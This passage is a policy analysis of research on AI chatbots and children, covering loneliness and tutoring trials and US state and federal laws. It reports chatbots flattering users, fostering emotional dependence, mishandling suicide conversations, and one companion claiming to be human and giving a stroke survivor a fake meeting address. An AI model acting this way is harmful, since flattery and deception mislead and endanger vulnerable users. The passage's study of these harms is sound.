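Random assignment can separate these explanations, but nearly all the experiments on companionship have enrolled adults. In a 2025 trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or by voice and on different kinds of topic. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were having a bad month may have chatted more. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether having one at all makes people lonelier.

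*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a comparison group, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which is mildly reassuring about addiction. But the trial was too small to reliably detect small social effects. With about 90 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is several times the effects that researchers have found for social media. Experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companions made adults feel less lonely, at least in the short term.

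Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, an online research panel for adults, and paid a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The others gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for cheating. Relative to the others, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change measurably. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

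More than four-fifths of the participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so companionship can explain little of the result. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If the result came from ChatGPT replacing such conversations, a homework helper could also make a child a little lonelier by replacing calls to classmates, and a law that covers only AI companions would not apply to it. But children still see their classmates every day, so the effect could be smaller than in adults.

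The estimate is shaky. The data are consistent with values from almost zero to about 0.19. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results. Even so, the experiment needs repeating, preferably with whole classes of teenagers giving up chatbots together.

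The best evidence on flattery also comes from adults. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that leading chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Adults who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they trusted the flattering version more. The study measured what people said they intended after a short exchange. No study has followed children who receive such advice for a year to see whether they lose friends.

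### Trials of AI tutors

Researchers know more about tutoring because schools can assign pupils to groups and tests can measure the results within weeks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils got mathematics help from human tutors alone, and others from an AI model supervised by human tutors. Pupils in the AI group succeeded on new problems from the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small, a maker of the tutor ran it, and a supervised tutor is safer than one a child uses alone.

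The clearest warning comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a study in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school one of three kinds of help in mathematics practice sessions.

| Help during practice | Practice scores compared with textbook group | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | – | – |
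| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints written by teachers | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot had apparently used it to get answers. A company that reported only the practice scores could have advertised both chatbots as successes. The ordinary chatbot, which had the worse results, was also the one closest to what most teenagers use at home. The trial covered only a few sessions, so it does not show that chatbots damage children's ability to learn in general. But the results depended on the chatbot's design, which supports regulating the design rather than banning chatbots from homework.

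Newer trials are narrower in scope. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a five-month programming course for 1,047 high-school students in Taipei. All of them had the same tutoring chatbot, and the researchers varied only how the software chose the next problem. The results can therefore help a company improve its tutor, but they don't show whether a child is better off with one. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains, defined as within 0.25 standard deviations, from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, but the students were not children.

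*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes short randomised trials that teachers run in their own classrooms, because products change faster than studies can be completed. It tries these trials on Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at about 16. This should work well for exam answers, where a few weeks is long enough to see a difference.

### Help for distressed and disabled children

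Some of the most valuable benefits are nearly as hard to measure as the harms. Chatbots might help most when a child has no access to a counsellor. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who asked a chatbot for mental-health advice told no one about it. Some may have had nobody to tell, but others may have skipped a conversation that would have led to proper care.

Some trials have tested apps built for mental health support. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews trials with adolescents and young adults, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which an app improved resilience but not depression or anxiety. These results do not carry over to general chatbots or companions, which were not designed to provide mental health support.

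In a survey of 1,006 students who used the AI companion Replika, 30 (3%) wrote without being asked that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These students are a rare case of identifiable people whom a chatbot may have saved. But the survey had no comparison group, and they may have recovered anyway. Their reports are the same kind of evidence as the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, so anyone who accepts one set of cases as proof should accept the other. The reasonable conclusion from both is that a large effect on a few people is possible.

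The case for disability support relies mostly on expert opinion. In *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Brookings' Rebecca Winthrop counts assistive technology for children with learning differences among the good uses of AI. A teacher can sometimes tell the same day whether a tool helps a particular child, such as when software reads a worksheet aloud to a boy who cannot read it. But children with special needs are also more likely to say that a chatbot feels like a friend, so those with the most to gain from these tools may also be the most exposed to their risks.

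### Brookings' view that the risks outweigh the benefits

In January 2026, Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Its researchers consulted more than 500 pupils, parents, teachers and technologists across 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies and questioned a panel of experts. They called the project a premortem because they imagined what could go wrong while there was still time to prevent it.

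Their main reason is that the risks and benefits differ in kind. An AI tutor can improve a pupil's algebra, but overreliance on AI could weaken the pupil's ability to learn anything, along with the trust in teachers and classmates that learning depends on. This damage would also stop the child from enjoying the benefits. Winthrop distinguishes narrow use, which a teacher directs for a set purpose, from wide use, in which children talk directly to chatbots not designed for them. She thinks narrow use helps, but that wide use is common and does enough harm to outweigh that help.

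The Turkish trial supports the distinction between narrow and wide use, but the report's overall verdict has weaker support. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report does not systematically weigh its evidence, so a reader cannot tell how much of the verdict comes from trials and how much from worried interviewees. A premortem is also designed to find risks, so it can be expected to find many. The argument makes most sense as a precautionary judgement that a small chance of damage to a child's ability to learn matters more than a good chance of better marks. That is a defensible view about how bad each mistake would be, but the studies have not measured how likely the damage is.

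### How strong the evidence is

In the table below, "strong" means that good records or several tests agree. "Moderate" means that at least one sound experiment or a consistent set of accounts supports the claim. "Weak" means that nobody has ruled out other explanations for the evidence.

| Alleged effect | Strength of evidence | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms** | | |
| Chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide and self-harm | Strong that it happens; unknown how often in real use | Simulated teenagers, plus individual cases |
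| Chatbots contribute to suicides | Weak on cause in any one case; no estimate of the number | Children and adults |
| People use AI to make sexual images of children | Strong that it happens; rate unknown | Children |
| AI toys give dangerous or sexual answers | Strong for the few toys tested | Adults testing children's toys |
| AI toys slow social development | Almost none either way | Young children |
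| Some users become emotionally dependent | Moderate; share of users unknown | Teenagers and adults |
| Chatbot use increases loneliness | Moderate for a small effect | Adults |
| Flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel | Moderate, in the short term | Adults |
| Ordinary chatbots reduce what pupils learn from practice | Moderate, from one large trial | Teenagers |
| **Benefits** | | |
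| Well-designed tutors improve learning | Moderate, in the short term | Teenagers and adults |
| Purpose-built apps improve coping or mood | Moderate, with mixed results | Adolescents and young adults |
| General chatbots and companions relieve distress | Weak to moderate, in the short term | Mostly adults |
| Companions prevent suicides | Weak, from users' own reports | Students |
| AI tools help disabled children | Weak, though often easy to check in one child | Children |

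## Rules that restrict AI products until they are shown to be safe

Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and Washington have proposed or passed four kinds of rule that restrict children's access to AI products, or to parts of them, before anyone has proved that the products cause lasting harm. The rules differ in what triggers the restriction and what would lift it.

| Rule | Design | What triggers the restriction | What would lift it |
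|---|---|---|---|
| SB 867, California, signed 2026 | Product ban | A toy contains a companion chatbot | Taking the chatbot out, or the arrival of 1 January 2031 |
| AB 1064, California, vetoed 2025 | Capability standard | A companion chatbot could foreseeably do a child one of the listed harms | Showing that it could not |
| S9051B, New York, signed 2026 | Feature ban | A chatbot has one of twelve features, and the company has not established that the user is an adult | Removing the feature, or checking the user's age |
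| GUARD Act, US Senate bill | Age ban | The chatbot is an AI companion, and the user has not proved to be an adult | Proof of age, or a redesign that ends the companionship |

Only AB 1064 would have let a company keep offering an unchanged product to children by producing evidence about it. Under the other three, a company has to change the product, check the customer's age or wait, even if the product does well in tests.

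### California's toy moratorium

The toy ban passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 74–1. In the Assembly privacy committee's analysis (2026), Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, calls it precautionary and argues that a pause gives the state time to develop safety standards. Senator Padilla's office makes the same argument.

The Reason Foundation objects that the ban treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as a toy without them, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. California's other toy laws set standards for specific hazards and require makers to meet them. The foundation adds that a four-year freeze would limit what legislators can learn from manufacturers about safer designs. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which backed the bill, notes that ordinary interactive toys and educational technology stay legal.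 That partly answers the objection that the ban is too broad, but it doesn't address the failure to give credit for safety. A toymaker can still sell a safer toy in Nevada and may want to be ready for 2031, but until then it will earn nothing in California from the improvement.

The ban also does not closely match the evidence used to support it. Legislators were alarmed by what toys said about matches, knives and sex, but the act defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across several conversations. A toy that kept no memory between conversations might therefore be legal, even though it could still tell a child where to find matches. According to the committee's analysis, three of the four toys in the best-known test ran on some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models. Making model suppliers enforce their own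 age limits would have been a narrower remedy.

The four-year ban leaves barely enough time for a useful study. If researchers spent a year recruiting families, two years following them and a year analysing the results, they would have to start on the day the ban took effect. The act does not clearly permit such a study. It exempts bots used only for "internal research", which may cover a company's own laboratory but not a trial in children's homes. An exemption for supervised trials, with a report due in 2030, would have made the ban much more useful.

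Shops may remove more toys than the act requires. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The California Retailers Association asked the legislature to make shops liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the enacted text does not include that limit. A shop that cannot tell whether a toy retains information about its owner therefore has good reason to stop selling all talking toys.

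### Can a maker prove that a chatbot is incapable of harm?

AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Governor Newsom supported the aim but feared the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He also argued that children cannot prepare for a world full of AI if the state keeps them from using it. He instead signed a milder bill on disclosure and suicide protocols, and he signed Adam's Law a year later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1064, accused him of siding with Big Tech over bereaved families. Her criticism may be fair politically, but it does not settle whether any maker could have met the bill's standard.

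Some makers could check everything a product would say before selling it. In 2015 the toy company Mattel sold Hello Barbie, a doll that answered children by choosing from thousands of prewritten lines. Somebody at Mattel could read every line and confirm that none mentioned suicide. (Mattel withdrew the doll over privacy concerns.) A language model composes new sentences, so its maker can't read them all in advance and can only test a sample.

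Testing a sample of conversations cannot show that a chatbot will never fail. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule for estimating how common an unobserved event could be, a chatbot that passed a million test conversations without encouraging self-harm could still do so in up to three conversations per million. If a million children each talked to it once a day, that could mean three such conversations a day. The SAFE-Teen study ran only about 1,800 conversations per chatbot, so even a chatbot that never failed in the study could have a failure rate as high as one in 600.

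Because studies like SAFE-Teen have made most failures easy to anticipate, the word "foreseeably" might not have softened the standard much, even if a court had asked only what a careful company ought to anticipate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, raised a related problem in a letter to Newsom, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). Some children will foreseeably pose as adults, so makers might withhold a chatbot from California altogether or check everyone's age. The letter's worst-case estimate, a loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in state tax, is less convincing because it assumes that a bill about children's companions would stop most practical uses of AI in California.

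Newsom's worry about the wording seems justified, but legislators could have fixed it by, for example, requiring fewer than one harmful reply in 100,000 simulated crises. A company could show that its product met this standard by using software to run about 300,000 simulated conversations without a harmful reply, roughly ten times as many conversations as SAFE-Teen ran in total. Simulated teenagers are imperfect stand-ins for real ones, and each new model would need a new test, but companies would at least know what they had to prove.

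### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Common Sense Media's founder calling the law the strongest children's AI safety law in the country. The twelve features in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) fall into four groups.

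| Group | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings, even as a fictional character; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Acting out a relationship | Claim a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user; offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies |
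| Holding attention | Flatter; ask unprompted questions about feelings; use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago; put engagement ahead of safety |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce sexually explicit material |

The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a conversation, including general-purpose ones. A company may offer these features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. It may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Anyone whose age it has not checked therefore gets the restricted version, which removes the advantage that companies had under COPPA from not knowing a user's age.

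A company can comply with a feature ban by switching the feature off. It can disable long-term memory in an afternoon, whereas proving that memory is harmless could take years. But nine of the twelve features consist of things the chatbot might output "at any point" in a conversation, and a company cannot just switch off flattery. In the SAFE-Teen study, telling chatbots to reduce emotional dependence greatly reduced failures but did not eliminate them. If each isolated compliment counts as a violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000, New York has in effect adopted the standard that AB 1064 would have set. A court might instead read "design features" to mean a pattern that the company built or tolerated, which would be more workable.

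Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. "Great work on that essay" might count as flattery, and a chatbot that introduces itself as a pupil's maths tutor might be claiming a professional relationship. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring and homework tools that pose none of the dangers of companion chatbots. The final law exempts tools for "research or technical assistance" that cannot discuss anything else, but a tutoring chatbot that can also discuss football would not qualify. CCIA (2026) wanted the restrictions to stop at 13, which would have left out Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

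The memory rule may make some conversations more dangerous. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are safe to take. Read literally, the law forbids the chatbot to use what she said on Monday. Legislators wanted to stop chatbots from using private details to build intimacy, but a chatbot needs the same details to notice a crisis that develops over weeks. The attorney general can write rules to carry out the law, and an exception for crisis detection would be a sensible first one.

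### Banning companions by age

The GUARD Act would keep AI companions from everyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The original bill would have required an age check for every chatbot, but the committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires one only for companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that also show affection, respond to emotional disclosures, or present themselves as characters or sentient beings.

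On the day the act took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until they verified that its owner was an adult. They would also have to check new users and periodically recheck old ones, with penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill has no end date, and favourable research would not lift the ban on minors using companions. A general chatbot might also count as a companion partway through a conversation, if a teenager using it for homework starts to describe a bad week at home. A cautious company could respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss feelings with minors, including some who have nobody else to tell.

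On 29 October 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters. Nolan (2025) reports that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. In a statement quoted by K-12 Dive, the company also cited questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which means that better filters might not be enough.

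Namvarpour and colleagues found that some teenagers supported stronger protection for minors but felt that age limits took away something that helped them cope. These teenagers wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice before withdrawing access. Because the date was known in advance, the withdrawal would also have made a good natural experiment, but only if somebody had surveyed the teenagers during those 27 days.

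Some young people probably still get around the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the service's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade by giving a false age, though its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. Namvarpour and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a user left rather than submit to a face check.

### Age checks for 100 million users

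New York's law and the GUARD Act both depend on telling minors from adults, but neither sets a maximum error rate. The GUARD Act requires "reasonable certainty". To see what that could mean, suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and can set its age check to be lenient or strict. The error rates below are illustrative assumptions.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
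|---|---|---|
| Minors who pass as adults | 5%, or 500,000 | 1%, or 100,000 |
| Adults whom the check treats as minors | 5%, or 4.5 million | 15%, or 13.5 million |
| Share of adults among all those treated as minors | 32% | 58% |

Even a check that is right 95% of the time misclassifies nine adults for every child it wrongly admits, because the service has nine times as many adults as children. The strict check keeps out another 400,000 children but misclassifies another 9 million adults, or about 22 adults per child. It is worthwhile only if admitting one child is at least about 22 times as bad as treating one adult as a child.

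The harm from misclassifying an adult as a minor depends on the rule. In New York, the adult gets a chatbot that doesn't flatter and remembers personal matters only briefly. Under the GUARD Act, the same adult loses access to the companion until a second check succeeds. If four-fifths of the 4.5 million adults in the lenient case then showed identification, 3.6 million would have handed over a document and 900,000 would still be locked out. A stricter age check is therefore more acceptable under a feature ban than under an age ban. New York also requires companies to offer at least one age-check method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and generally to delete the data immediately afterwards.

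The totals give little indication of which children get through. It is fairly easy to tell from a face that somebody is nine, but not whether they are 17 or 18, so many of the 500,000 would be almost adults. A nine-year-old is more likely to get in by borrowing a parent's phone, which a check at sign-up cannot prevent. The error rates also matter only if companies carry out the checks, which Australian children say social media platforms often have not done.

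### Are bans really recalls?

In *From Bans to Recalls*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes pre-market approval for AI companions, an idea borrowed from drug regulation. A company would first have to show that its product stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. An agency could order recalls of products already in use. Companies would have to report harms and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with a companion, and schools might have to report on AI tutors that pupils treat as friends.

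A company can carry out a recall without taking the product back. Carmakers already repair some defects with remote software updates, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature the same way. If a foreign company refused, Apple and Google could remove its app from their American stores. Bernstein expects agencies to order recalls rarely, since most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary and companies act because they know the agency can force them.

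This system would take years to build, so Bernstein argues that legislators should pass the existing bills and think of them as recalls. The GUARD Act and New York's law take products that simulate relationships away from minors until the makers redesign them, as a recall would, but don't prohibit chatbots in general. She thinks the word "ban" needlessly provokes fears of a nanny state. She would not call a law a recall if it let parents consent to an AI companion, because some children would then keep the unsafe product.

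The comparison to a recall works fairly well for New York, where a company can remove a feature and keep serving teenagers. It works less well for the GUARD Act, because a carmaker that repairs faulty brakes can sell the same car again, while an AI companion can return to minors only if it stops simulating friendship. That is reasonable if simulated friendship is itself the defect, but evidence on whether it harms children is missing. SB 867 is even less like a recall, since it bars even repaired companion toys.

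After a recall, someone also has to confirm that the product has been fixed, and none of these rules appoints anyone to do so. FoloToy relied on its own judgement when it put its talking bear back on sale after a safety review. An agency with the power Bernstein describes could have tested the bear first, and this is probably the most useful part of her proposal.

Some of her conditions for approval are harder to meet than others. A company can test guardrails with simulated users and measure excessive use in a trial lasting a few weeks. But showing that a companion leaves friendships intact requires children to use it for some time. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations would take a trial of more than 3,000 families, which a small toymaker could hardly afford to recruit. Bernstein envisages testing recalled products "on a limited basis" before they return, so her system, unlike a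 plain moratorium, could produce this evidence.

She also argues that delay is a choice, because each month without action tests the product on all its users and leaves more of them dependent on it. This is a strong argument for acting before a product becomes common, for example before most homes have AI toys. But recalling an AI companion would immediately distress teenagers who already confide in it.

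### Whether strict rules push children towards general chatbots

A child who loses access to one product may switch to a worse one. Hallitschke and colleagues describe a related problem called protective-design pre-emption, in which companies release general chatbots first and child-centred versions months or years later, after children have got used to the general ones. When Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023, for example, only American adults could use it at first. The general products are also free, more capable and popular with children's friends, while a child usually needs an adult's permission, and sometimes money, to use the safer ones.

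Their best evidence comes from places that provided an alternative. Among American children who had access to a child-centred platform, more than half still used another one most often. Estonia gave upper-secondary pupils a learning app called ITI, but after the first year they still used other platforms more. They complained that ITI asked too many questions, although this may be what makes it a good tutor. In a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese pupils, general-purpose AI raised homework scores by 18%, but scores on closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months.

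Hallitschke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured pre-emption. Their examples also come from places where general chatbots were freely available, so they show that children often prefer those products, not that restrictions drive children towards them. The worry is still plausible, but a ban would increase total harm only if enough children switched to a more harmful substitute. If the substitute is three times as harmful as the banned product, the ban still reduces total harm if fewer than a third of the children switch. If the substitute is only slightly more harmful, nearly all of them would have to switch for the ban to increase total harm.

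By this measure, the toy ban looks fairly safe for four-year-olds, who mostly cannot open ChatGPT by themselves, though some parents may hand them a phone instead. It is riskier for twelve-year-olds because they can open ChatGPT themselves. New York's law leaves less room for switching because it also covers general chatbots, so a child who moves from one chatbot to another should meet the same restrictions. That child would be left with an adult's account or a service that ignores the law. The GUARD Act would let a teenager move from a companion chatbot to a plain homework chatbot, which is part of its purpose. AB 1064 could have had the worst effect of the four if makers had withdrawn their children's versions and relied on weak age checks to keep children out of the adult ones.

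## Rules that allow AI products and require evidence from their makers

Adam's Law (SB 1119) lets children in California keep using companion chatbots while the companies that offer them gather evidence about the risks. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Adam Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the law. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), adopts several of the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose.

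### From risk assessment to audit

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. It has to summarise its test results, describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. A chatbot already in use needs no assessment until the company substantially changes it.

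An earlier version of the bill also required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed that duty, so the law now regulates how companies respond to risks but does not limit the risk that remains.

The law requires companies to check every two years that representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This is the only test with real children that the law requires, and companies do not have to measure whether their chatbots make children lonelier.

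If a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight, the company must refer her to a crisis service. If it judges the threat credible and imminent, it must also either alert a parent with a linked account or connect her directly to a helpline. The text of the law lets the company choose the helpline, although the press release says the company must notify a parent in such a case. If the company learns from her conversations that she has seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

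By default, the chatbot may not draw on earlier conversations, but the law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's memory rule has no such exception.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default time limits and each company's channel for incident reports |
| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general's channel for complaints; first tests of the controls |
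| 1 January 2029 | First audits of existing chatbots, for companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for smaller companies |

Audits repeat every two years. From 2029, a large company also needs an audit before it releases a new chatbot, or a modified one that its own risk assessment shows to be riskier for children. This resembles pre-market approval, but the auditor cannot stop the release.

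The company chooses and pays the auditor. Adam's Law requires the auditor to be independent, but the version of its audit section that should take effect does not define independence. A separate law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work or seeking a job with the company during the audit. But it applies these rules to auditors on a state register, which may not open until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the first audits, so much of the first round could take place before the rules apply.

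### What the attorney general and the public see

| Evidence | Attorney general | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No routine copy | A general description of the company's safeguards |
| Full audit report | On request, for cause, with some redactions | Nothing |
| Company's summary of the audit | Within 30 business days | A high-level version within 90 days |
| Incidents reported to the company | No routine copy | Nothing |
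| Complaints to the attorney general | All of them | No duty to publish |

A company officer must confirm that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft would have given the attorney general full audit reports instead of a summary, and the attorney general would have published findings each year.

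SB 243, the 2025 law that Adam's Law builds on, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The office will post the data online. The first reports will cover a period before the new crisis rules begin, so they could serve as a baseline.

But the counts will be hard to interpret. A company may report few referrals because few of its users are distressed, or because its chatbot misses most of those who are. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine's chats alone could have added more than 100 referrals to such a report, but the report would not have shown that he died.

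### Other ways to obtain the evidence

A regulator can also demand evidence under powers it already has. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. It also asked how they enforce age restrictions and use personal information from conversations. Such orders allow a broad study without a specific enforcement case (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

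More than a year after those answers were due, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a newer investigation, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is unclear whether the newer investigation grew out of the 2025 inquiry. Even if the 2025 inquiry has helped the FTC, it has so far given parents and state legislators no information.

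The inquiry also concentrated on children. Two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), wrote to the agency urging it to study older people at risk as well. They described a man named Wongbandue, whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. Adam's Law would not require a risk assessment to consider someone like him, because the assessment covers only harm to under-18s.

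The European Union's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to children's mental health. Californian researchers have no such right. With this data, researchers could examine, for example, whether teenagers who begin confiding in a social network's built-in chatbot then message their friends less. This could reveal a slow harm that no single family would report. But the EU right applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes most companion apps, and stand-alone chatbots do not clearly fit the law's categories.

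An early draft of California's Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers a weaker form of access, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. They could have studied anonymised and aggregated audit data, but the enacted law omits this provision. Researchers could have learned from the data which safeguards fail most often, but not what happens to a child over several years.

In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science proposes a review after enactment. Companies would file risk assessments with the state's behavioural-health agency and report crisis referrals and inappropriate replies. One year later, the commission would assess the quality of the data and recommend improvements. A review that early could show that two companies count referrals differently, but it would come too soon to detect most harms that develop slowly.

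The commission also suggests that local mental-health services record crises associated with digital products. This may be its most useful idea, because the figures would not depend on what companies choose to notice. Another option would exempt chatbots with demonstrated safeguards from some rules, which, unlike California's toy ban, would reward good evidence. These are still proposals, and the commission concedes that no Virginia agency has the technical expertise to oversee them.

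None of these arrangements guarantees a long study of children. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress that the commission summarises, would require a four-year federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health. But the bill would also block state laws on the same matters, so states might lose some of their own protections.

### Where the process can fail

Under Adam's Law, a company chooses the tests, runs them and makes the first judgement about whether its safeguards are reasonable. It also has a reason to judge those safeguards favourably. If a large company's risk assessment shows that a new version is riskier for children, the company must pay for an audit before releasing it. Otherwise, it can release the version straight away and wait for the next regular audit.

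The audit only partly corrects this. The auditor reports whether the company set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and must document any tests of the company's safeguards. But the law sets no maximum failure rate for the auditor to apply. If a company's chatbot mishandled half of indirect signs of suicide risk, as the chatbots in the SAFE-Teen study did, the company could add a safeguard that helps a little and leave a court to decide later whether that was reasonable.

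The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that having to publish internal analyses could make companies less candid, and an auditor probably does learn more when the findings stay private. But a parent choosing between two chatbots then cannot compare their audit results. Publishing a few standard figures, such as the failure rate on a common test, would let parents compare companies without exposing the rest of the report.

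Incident reports are misleading without a denominator, meaning the number of children or conversations the incidents came from. If one company receives 100 reports and has 10 million child users, while another receives 20 and has 100,000, the second has fewer reports in total but 20 times as many per child. Even rates can mislead, because a company that hides its reporting form will receive fewer reports.

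No test result or incident rate automatically bars children from using a chatbot. The attorney general can ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol, but not over a careless risk assessment. A company that follows every required step might break no rule even if its chatbot still harms children.

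### What a binding trigger would look like

A legislature could decide in advance which results would force a change. In a hypothetical example, a company's million child users have 30,000 conversations a year in which they mention suicidal thoughts. An independent auditor takes a random sample of 2,000 of these conversations, with names removed, and counts how many times the chatbot encouraged self-harm, explained a method or failed to offer help. The law sets a limit of 0.5%, or 10 conversations in the sample, and a review date of 1 March each year.

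| Harmful conversations in the sample | What the auditor can conclude | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is very probably below 0.5% | Children keep access until the next review |
| 5 to 15 | The true rate could be on either side of the limit | No new child accounts; open-ended chat closes to all children unless a new sample within 90 days has 4 or fewer |
| 16 or more | The true rate is very probably above 0.5% | Open-ended chat closes to children, after notice and help finding other support, until a new sample has 4 or fewer |
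| No data by 1 March | Nothing | Same as for 16 or more |

Suppose the auditor finds 12 harmful conversations, or 0.6%. That implies about 180 in the whole year, although the true number could plausibly be between 90 and 310. If only one in 20 of those 180 led to a complaint, there would be nine complaints.

With 12 in the sample, the company cannot show that its chatbot meets the limit, and a regulator cannot show that it doesn't, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A strictly precautionary rule would close the chatbot to children at a count of five, and a strictly evidence-first rule would close it only at 16. The rule in the table lets existing users continue for 90 days and requires the company to show by then that the chatbot meets the limit.

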